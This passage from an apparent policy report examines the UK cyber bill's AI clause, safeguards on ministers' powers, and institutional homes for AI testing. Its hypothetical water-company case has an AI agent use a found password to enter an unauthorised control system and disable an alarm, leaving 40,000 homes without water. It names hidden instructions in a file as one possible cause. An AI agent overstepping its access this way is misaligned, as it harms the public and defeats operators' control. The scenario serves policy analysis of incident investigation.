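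Smith complained on 24 October that the following Monday would probably be the only real chance to examine the clause in either House. MPs had another chance four weeks later, but the complaint about limited scrutiny is still fair. No Commons committee took evidence on the clause or went through its wording, and the July reports came too early to cover it. Debates on Lords amendments are a poor substitute for committee work because MPs have to consider all the Lords' changes in a short time.

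Ministers have a reasonable defence, because Parliament had been asking them to act on AI for months. In July senior lawmakers complained that the bill did not deal with AI effectively, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Waiting for a separate AI bill might have taken years. The clause was not a complete surprise either, because Narayan had told Parliament on 12 October that the government was looking at AI changes to the bill.

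In the same statement, he promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the organisations that would have to carry them out. The amendment appeared a week later. A week is too short for serious consultation on powers over some of the world's largest companies, so most of it will have to happen after Parliament has agreed to the powers. Companies can still influence the regulations then, but MPs will have lost the chance to amend the clause that authorises them.

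Some of the delay may have come from the reorganisation of Whitehall. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons said that abolishing DSIT raised practical questions about continuity in the team responsible for the bill. James Morris, who runs a cyber security think tank, feared the bill could stall, but the Lords committee met in September as planned. It is harder to know whether the reorganisation left officials less time to work on the AI clause.

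### When an AI agent cuts off the water

Suppose a water company with 1.2 million customers buys an AI agent to reduce its electricity bill by choosing when to run the pumps. A British software firm built the agent on a Californian developer's model. One night the agent finds an engineer's password in a maintenance file and uses it to enter a control system it was not authorised to use. It then disables an alarm that kept restarting the pumps. At 6 a.m., staff discover that 40,000 homes have no water.

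#### Reporting

Under the bill, the company must send a first notification by 6 a.m. on Wednesday and a fuller report by 6 a.m. on Friday. Both go to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. In England, the Drinking Water Inspectorate handles these rules for the environment secretary.

The company may honestly report a pump failure because that is all it knows at the time. In evidence to MPs in January, the campaign group PauseAI UK (2026) warned about this problem and criticised the bill for classifying incidents by their effects rather than their causes, and for giving AISI no incident data. The Conservative amendment in February on new kinds of failure in autonomous systems would have helped by requiring the company to say whether the agent was involved.

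Without such a question on the form, someone at the inspectorate has to know enough about AI agents to ask. The inspectorate received only five reports of cyber incidents between January 2024 and October 2025, so it has had little practice even with ordinary hacking. If nobody there recognises the signs, AISI may never hear about the case.

#### Investigation

Three companies hold the evidence. The water company has the control system's logs, the software firm knows what instructions and permissions it gave the agent, and the developer may have a record of everything the model received and wrote. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Cyber security and resilience explanatory note* (2025) contains the official notes on the original bill, which include a clause on powers to require information. Those powers clearly help in getting evidence from the water company, but the October clause matters most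 for getting it from the developer, which is in California.

Investigators have to move quickly because AI developers often delete business customers' records after about 30 days. If an inspector spends five weeks working out which company to ask, the best evidence may be gone. The inspectorate therefore needs someone who can write a precise request in the first few days, naming the model version and the records to preserve.

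Other regulators would face the same pressure. Ofcom's Natalie Black told MPs that overseeing data centres meant "quite a substantial increase in responsibilities", according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Second sitting)*. At the same hearing, an MP passed on industry concerns that companies had reported few incidents under the existing rules and that regulators had done little to enforce those rules.

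#### Technical analysis

At least three explanations are plausible. A hacker may have hidden instructions in a file that the agent read. The software firm may have given the agent far more access than it needed. Or the model may tend to get round obstacles when someone gives it a target. Each explanation would make a different company chiefly responsible.

To find out, AISI could build a copy of the control system and run the agent on the same task many times. If the agent uses the stolen password in 3 per cent of runs, the chance of missing this behaviour in all *n* runs is 0.97ⁿ, which is about 54 per cent for 20 runs. Testers would need 99 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

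AISI's researchers can do this work, but few of them will know how a pumping station behaves, and water engineers, who do, may never have tested an AI model. The government needs a way to bring the two groups together within days. In October it was still developing its plan for responding to serious incidents with AI agents.

#### An order to the developer

If the model is at fault, ministers might order the developer to test for the problem. Telling the developer to run 500 specified scenarios on the current model, send the full results within 14 days and explain any change it makes would be better than telling it to "make the model safe", which would be almost impossible to enforce. Few people understand both model testing and administrative law well enough to write such a specific order.

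The developer may object that the tests are unrealistic or would expose trade secrets. Officials then have to judge whether the objection is valid. If they can't, they will probably either give way or insist on a badly designed test.

Other water companies may meanwhile be using the same agent. According to Business Quarter, the bill's duty to warn affected customers covers data centre operators, digital service providers and companies that manage IT systems. The software firm might be covered, but the AI developer might not. The regulator or the National Cyber Security Centre would then have to send the warning, which they can do only if someone has identified the cause.

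### Safeguards on ministers' powers

Parliament has several ways to keep control of powers like these, and each has a different weakness.

| Safeguard | How it could apply to the AI clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The powers end after three years unless both Houses renew them | A government with a large majority can renew them easily |
| Affirmative vote | Both Houses approve each set of regulations | MPs can't amend them and hardly ever reject them |
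| Published criteria | Ministers explain in advance when they would inspect a developer or order tests | Vague criteria can justify almost anything |
| Independent technical advice | Outside experts assess an order before it takes effect | It slows urgent orders, and many of the experts have ties to developers |
| Appeals | A developer can challenge an order before a tribunal | Nobody appeals when a minister wrongly does nothing |
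| Standing committee | The same group of MPs or peers reviews how ministers use the powers | It can criticise a decision but can't overturn it |

An expiry date is a stronger check on ministers than the table suggests. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit, with a Commons vote every six months. MPs never voted the powers down, but ministers gave up some of the powers before having to defend them again. An expiry date on the AI clause would also give Parliament the full debate it missed this autumn, and by then there should be some evidence of how ministers had used the powers.

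Britain already requires published criteria for another broad power. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine and block company takeovers, including those involving AI, but they had to publish a statement of how they expected to use the power before they could call in a deal. In a similar statement for the AI clause, ministers could say, for instance, that they would order tests after an agent disrupted an essential service, or when AISI had specific evidence that a model could do so. This would settle much of the uncertainty over what triggers the powers.

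The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 offers a model for technical advice. A company that receives certain surveillance notices can ask the home secretary to review them, and the home secretary must then consult a technical board and a senior judge. This safeguard is limited because expert review can improve a decision without making it public. The Home Office used the same Act for the secret demand to Apple.

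Secrecy is also a problem in the cyber bill, which has a separate power to give companies directions on national security grounds. In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise these directions even when ministers had redacted them, and the minister answered "Yes". Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Spencer raised the matter again in a point of order two weeks later, after the committee had received a letter. MPs shouldn't have to settle something this important by correspondence. The bill could name a committee with security clearance, such as the Intelligence and Security Committee, and require ministers to show it every direction in full.

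The safeguards should probably depend on how much damage a wrong decision could do. Asking a developer for its logs is a small burden, so published criteria and an annual report to Parliament may be enough. An order for expensive tests also needs a quick appeal process. A power to take a model off the market would need independent advice and, except in an emergency, approval before it took effect. If Parliament imposed the heaviest safeguards on every power, a developer's logs could be lost before a request for them was approved.

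### Harm outside essential services

Neither Smith's account nor the government's mentions a power to halt a model. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had already proposed one in a Commons amendment that would have allowed regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out the text, under which ministers could order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it uses. The proposal included a duty to report.

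Such a power would be useful against an agent running in Slough but not against one running in Virginia, and closing a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that rely on it. Kelly's article made the related objection that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. The bill's national security directions might let ministers tell the water company to disconnect its agent, which would be slower but less disruptive.

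The bill's focus on essential services excludes many other victims. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, Narayan defended this narrow scope by saying the bill concentrated on services whose failure poses an "imminent threat to life". In committee, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp questioned the logic of the list, pointing out that the pandemic had already shown which groups and organisations were essential, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. Narayan later had to write to MPs to explain why the bill left out the food sector.

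A narrow scope makes sense because a regulator that had to watch every shop and factory could not do it well. But serious harm can also occur in businesses the bill doesn't cover. Carmaking is not an essential service under the bill, yet the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for weeks and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. If an AI agent did the same to a supermarket chain, investigators might have no right to examine the model.

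The clause also does little for a person persuaded by a chatbot to stop taking medication, or for a job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool. It would not obviously cover a model that helped someone design a pathogen, unless an essential service used the same model. A developer that uses a new model only inside its own laboratory would fall outside the bill because it has no British customers, although AISI's directors were most worried about AI that companies use to build more AI.

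## Where technical expertise should sit: lessons from earlier institutions

If an AI agent cut off a town's water, the water inspectorate would have the legal powers, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would know most about hackers, and AISI would have the staff who understand the model. A private firm might have tested the agent a year earlier for the company that sold it. Britain could put more of its AI expertise in any of these organisations.

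| Home | Speed | Pay freedom | Access to secrets | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team inside a department | Can start within weeks | Needs exceptions to civil service rules | Whatever companies agree to show it | Low, since ministers can move or close it | None of its own, but it can persuade ministers |
| Body within the security services | Fast once it exists | Limited, though the work attracts people | The best, including intelligence | Low, and outsiders see little of its work | Usually advice only |
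| Statutory regulator | Takes years to create | Better if it can charge fees | Legal rights to information in its own field | High | Licences, inspections and penalties |
| Private firms that the state checks | Grows as fast as customers pay | Complete | Whatever the client shares | Weak if the client pays | None, unless a law or a buyer insists on a pass |

These are tendencies, and good management can overcome some of them. One regulator told MPs in February that about 60 per cent of its cyber team came from the private sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so a regulator can hire specialists without paying start-up salaries.

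### The National Cyber Security Centre

Before 2016, a British company under cyberattack might have dealt with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, or with one of several smaller public bodies. In October 2016, ministers merged these organisations' cyber work into the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They kept the new centre inside GCHQ but gave it an office in central London and a duty to talk to the public.

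The National Cyber Security Centre can't fine anyone, so its best early results came from work it could do itself. For example, its staff looked for websites that imitated British organisations and asked hosting companies to take them down. The National Audit Office reported in 2019 that Britain's share of the world's phishing attacks, which trick people into handing over passwords, had fallen from 5.3 to 2.2 per cent in two years.

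Advice works less well when following it costs money. In March and April 2017, NHS Digital warned hospitals to fix the weakness that the WannaCry attack exploited that May. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. The National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had acted on the warnings.

The NCSC has the same problem with businesses. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told MPs that after years of working mainly with IT staff, it had shifted to a stronger message for boardrooms, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Boards that hear this message can still adopt new technology such as AI instead of replacing old systems, a choice Horne said organisations have to make.

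Part of the NCSC's strength comes from staff on loan from industry, under a scheme called Industry100. A witness from NCC Group, which sells cyber security services, told MPs that foreign delegations come to Britain to learn about the scheme. AISI would find it harder to copy, because only a handful of firms build frontier models, while thousands work in cyber security. Google would be unlikely to want an OpenAI employee present while AISI tested Gemini.

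Moving AISI into GCHQ would give its researchers better intelligence on foreign developers and on attempts to steal models. But security vetting would shrink an already small pool of recruits, and secrecy would make it harder to publish results or share test software with universities. The two bodies already have a partnership, which provides much of the benefit without these drawbacks.

### The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority

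Britain had no law on IVF when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived that way, was born in 1978. In 1982 ministers asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Her 1984 report recommended a statutory licensing body and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

Parliament took six years to pass the law, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in August 1991. In the interim, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme. The scheme worked fairly well without legal force, partly because the two organisations had influence over researchers' grants and doctors' reputations. AISI has no comparable influence over AI developers.

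The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Creating an embryo outside the body without a licence is a crime. Most of the regulator's money comes from clinics' fees. By law, its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of its other members can come from those professions. An AI regulator could apply a similar rule to former employees of AI developers, provided it also had enough of them on its staff.

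The authority has overseen some very controversial science. In 2017 it gave a Newcastle clinic the first licence for a treatment that uses a small amount of a donor's DNA to prevent inherited disease, two years after Parliament voted to allow it. In 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight healthy babies. A strict regulator helped a new treatment win public acceptance, and the Commons business committee hopes one would do the same for AI.

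The HFEA's powers have dated, however. In 2023 it asked ministers for a wider range of penalties, including fines, because it had few options between mild measures and action against a clinic's licence. It cannot control clinics' prices, and can only publish ratings of the unproven extras that some of them sell. Its legal independence gave it limited protection, as the coalition government proposed to abolish it in 2010 and dropped the idea only in 2013.

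Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research lasted because it is easy to check and because embryos develop at the same speed now as they did in 1984. Researchers could not keep an embryo alive for even 13 days until 2016, so for decades the law banned something no one could yet do. No one has found such a simple and durable limit for AI.

Geography is an even more important difference between regulating fertility clinics and regulating AI. The HFEA oversees a little over 100 clinics, all in the UK, and its inspectors can enter any of them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most of the leading AI models are developed by American and Chinese firms outside UK jurisdiction. People can use these models without leaving the UK, while patients who want to avoid its fertility rules have to travel abroad.

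The HFEA also has a narrow job. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an AI oversight body with strong enforcement powers to regulate the entire supply chain, which could include thousands of companies. The HFEA's record is better evidence for licensing a few frontier developers than for licensing everyone who builds on their models.

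### The Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers announced the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, and Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor, became its chair the following month. She reported directly to the prime minister. Her team combined civil servants with people from the drug industry and signed contracts before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

By early December 2020, the UK government had agreed to buy up to 267 million doses of five Covid-19 vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, according to the National Audit Office. Buying several was sensible because it raised the chance that at least one would work. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, that chance was 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Ministers could take the same approach to AI safety research by paying for several ways to monitor AI agents and accepting that most may fail.

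The taskforce worked through contracts, and drug companies wanted its money. Frontier developers need Britain's money much less. AISI's £120 million in the 2026 Budget is about 4 per cent of what the taskforce expected to spend on those five vaccines, and AISI isn't buying anything from the developers.

Bingham's team had strong reasons to want a quick approval, but the medicines regulator, the MHRA, decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective. That separation made the approvals much easier to trust. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the MHRA, and the AI Taskforce and AISI share a department.

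An outside leader can also bring conflicts of interest. Bingham took leave from her investment firm and had to declare her holdings, which was manageable for a job of about seven months but would be harder in a permanent post. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Matt Clifford's two roles in September, it asked whether some conflicts were too serious for a person to manage by stepping out of particular decisions. It also asked how ARIA would protect the commercially valuable information it receives, and an AI testing body would hold even more of this information.

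Ministers broke up the Vaccine Taskforce in 2022 and divided its work between the UK Health Security Agency and the Office for Life Sciences. A temporary team suits a finite task such as obtaining a vaccine, but testing frontier AI has no obvious end, because developers release new models within months of the last and each one needs testing.

### The Government Digital Service

The Government Digital Service (GDS) began in 2011, after the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox advised ministers to put one team in charge of the government's online services. It sat in the Cabinet Office under the minister Francis Maude, who was willing to quarrel with colleagues on its behalf. Mike Bracken came from the *Guardian* to run GDS.

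Unlike most technical teams in government, the Government Digital Service (GDS) could block other departments' work. Departments needed Cabinet Office approval for large technology projects, and GDS staff could stop a poor online service from going live. GDS also built GOV.UK, which launched in October 2012, replaced the government's two main websites and later absorbed hundreds of others.

Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015 and Bracken resigned the same year, followed by several senior colleagues. Departments began to get their way more often. In 2017 the National Audit Office found that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as it grew.

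The clearest failure was Verify, a system for proving your identity online. GDS expected 25 million people to use it by 2020. The audit office reported that it had 3.6 million users by February 2019, and that fewer than half of the people who tried to sign up succeeded. The shortfall was partly due to the product, but HM Revenue and Customs also preferred its own system and nobody made it switch. Ministers split GDS's responsibilities in 2021, reunited them in 2025 and moved GDS to the culture department in 2026.

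GDS's authority came from a minister's support, so weakening it didn't require repealing a law. AISI is similarly exposed. It has the prime minister's attention now, but a successor with other interests could let it decline without a vote in Parliament. Putting AISI in statute would make that harder, but would not guarantee its budget. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was created by statute, and its budget was still cut.

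GDS is a poor guide to how AISI might control companies, because GDS dealt with government departments. A government can direct its own departments without new legislation, and they can't move abroad to avoid its control.

### Whether the tester should also regulate

A body that both tests and regulates AI could act on its findings the same day. The usual objection is that companies will tell an adviser things they would hide from a regulator, and the best British evidence for this comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

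Companies were once reluctant to consult the NCSC about cyberattacks, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, because they feared it would pass the details to the ICO, which can fine them for losing people's data. In 2019 the NCSC's chief executive promised that it would never give a regulator specific information without first seeking the victim's consent, as quoted in IT Pro's *NCSC will no longer flag security breaches to data regulator*. The NCSC and the ICO made a similar promise in a formal memorandum in September 2023.

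That second promise suggests that the first had not fully worked. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU* said clients were still asking whether the NCSC would tell the ICO. If a well-known body with a public pledge needs years to win companies' trust, AISI could quickly lose their trust by becoming a regulator.

Horne regards the NCSC's non-regulatory role as essential to its work with business, according to a summary of his evidence by Beyond the Vote. He runs the NCSC, so he is well placed to know, but his own organisation would have to change if it became a regulator. No one has measured how many more companies come forward because the NCSC can't punish them.

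A more basic difficulty in applying this to AI is that the developer of a dangerous model may have caused the problem, whereas a company that calls the NCSC is usually a victim and wants help immediately. A developer with a launch planned may prefer that AISI find nothing until afterwards.

The NCSC also works alongside a regulator, the ICO. A company that loses personal data may have to tell the ICO, whatever it tells the NCSC. The 2023 memorandum even raised the possibility of lower fines for companies that cooperate with the NCSC, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC*. So companies may be candid with the NCSC partly because the ICO can fine them. The NCSC's experience supports keeping AISI separate from a frontier regulator, but gives little support to having AISI without a regulator.

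The separation between advising and regulating is also incomplete. Under the 2018 cyber rules (reproduced by Cyber Policy Portal), GCHQ must cooperate with the authorities that enforce them. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the NCSC would also receive a copy of each compulsory incident report. If companies remain as open with the NCSC once it receives these reports, the argument that advisers must stay well away from regulation will look weaker.

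Companies report problems even to bodies that can close them down. Fertility clinics typically report several hundred incidents a year to the HFEA, because hiding one is a breach of the rules. But a legal duty to report isn't enough if the threshold for reporting is too high. The ICO told MPs in February that it received very few reports under the existing cyber rules, according to Parallel Parliament.

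Separation also has drawbacks. Ofcom's Natalie Black told MPs that sharing information between the regulators and the NCSC was too difficult, and that Ofcom relied on the NCSC to lead on threats (Parallel Parliament). At the same hearing, the Labour MP Allison Gardner said businesses could face as many as 14 regulators, some with conflicting guidance (TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*). A frontier regulator that could not see AISI's results would add to the confusion.

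Air safety suggests a solution to part of this dilemma. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter a crash site, seize evidence and question witnesses, but it does not assign blame or punish anyone. The Civil Aviation Authority is the regulator. Investigators publish their findings, but the law protects cockpit recordings from release unless a court orders it. AISI could likewise have a legal right to examine models and developers' records, and leave penalties to another body. Developers could then no longer refuse to answer, though they would still worry that a published finding might lead to a fine.

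The Tony Blair Institute preferred a milder arrangement, based on the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data. The guardian is independent of the health department by statute and issues guidance, while the ICO handles enforcement. The institute also wanted AISI to have a mandate to share relevant findings with sector regulators, with protection for trade secrets. That would help a regulator such as the MHRA, but it would not give AISI access to a model that a developer withheld.

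Publicity might persuade developers to give AISI access to their models before release. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused such access and to report its reasons. This needs no new law and suits an advisory body. It would embarrass a company that refused in order to protect its launch date, but probably not one that refused at the White House's request.

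### Private firms as testers

Britain already uses private firms to check compliance with public standards. In cyber security, the NCSC writes a framework and commercial assessors provide independent evidence of whether organisations meet it, as NCSC's *Cyber Security Resilience Bill policy statement* explains. AISI could take a similar approach by designing AI tests and having private firms run most of them. These firms set their own salaries, so AISI would depend less on persuading the Treasury to approve higher pay.

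Ministers set out their plans for this industry in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). They considered three ways to show customers that a checker is any good:

- professional certification or registration for individual assessors;
- a quality mark for a particular process, such as an audit for bias;
- accreditation of whole firms.

They chose to start with individuals because they thought the market too immature for the other two. Technical standards for AI are still developing, firms offer very different services, and a certificate can lock in a method that soon needs changing. Certification under one international scheme for computer security took six months to a year on average, and a frontier developer might release two or three models in that time.

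#### What accreditation would prove

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that assesses certifiers, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI (UKAS). UKAS examines the certifier, which then examines how a company manages its AI and issues the certificate. Certification can show that someone at the company keeps records, reviews risks and has authority to fix problems. It does not require anyone to find out whether the company's model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack a hospital.

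A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, is doing the groundwork for a wider profession. Its first-year tasks included a code of ethics and a list of the skills that assessors need. AISI and the National Physical Laboratory work on measurement, and the trade association techUK leads an industry group, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. techUK also reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. Its members include likely sellers of these services, but an insurer that refuses to cover an untested system could change a company's behaviour faster than most regulators could.

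Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set testing standards and that UKAS approve the firms that meet them. They point out that helping to set standards goes beyond AISI's remit and would need a political decision. It could also overstretch AISI's staff.

#### The market estimates

Ministers valued the British AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 companies and about 12,500 jobs. They thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to wider use of AI. That was nearly triple the forecast of about £6.5 billion they had made ten months earlier, in November 2024. Reaching £6.5 billion would require growth of about 18 per cent a year for 11 years, while reaching £18.8 billion would require about 30 per cent.

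It is unclear who produced the larger figure, £18.8 billion. The roadmap cites economic analysis by DSIT but does not show the calculation. A report from Imperial College London credits the consultancy Frontier Economics with a May 2024 market assessment, more than a year before ministers used the figure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, which brings the government's forecast forward by five years.

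Even the £1 billion figure for 2024 is a poor measure of independent checking, because the roadmap describes third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market, which also includes companies that build or use AI and sell tools to assess it. The quality of the tools is also uncertain. Ministers cited research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

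#### When the developer pays

A private tester also needs access, but developers may refuse to share training data or a model's inner workings, and a small firm with one big client is in a poor position to insist. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried "secure enclaves", sealed computing environments where an outsider can test a model but not copy it. These could protect both sides' secrets, but the developer still has to agree to take part.

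A harder problem is that companies pay their own auditors. KPMG audited the construction company Carillion for 19 years and earned £29 million from it. Carillion collapsed in 2018, months after KPMG approved its accounts, and the accounting regulator later fined KPMG a record £21 million.

Suppose a testing firm expects to earn £10 million from a developer over five years, and will lose the contract if it fails the next model. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will discover a lenient report, the penalty would have to exceed £200 million (£10 million ÷ 0.05) to make leniency unprofitable on average. Few testing firms could pay that. It would be more practical for a regulator to choose the tester and pay it from a levy on all developers, which would remove the temptation.

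In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-vetted staff examined its equipment for British networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, and later by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, oversaw its work and published an annual report.

The reports were blunt. In 2019 the board found serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Testing paid for by a company can therefore be honest if the state vets the testers and publishes the results. Huawei had a strong reason to accept this scrutiny, because British phone companies were buying its equipment and ministers could make those sales very difficult.

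The testers still couldn't make Huawei fix its software. In July 2020 ministers told phone companies to stop buying its 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by 2027. They changed their minds because the US had decided that May to restrict Huawei's supply of chips, which the NCSC thought would make the company's future products much harder to check.
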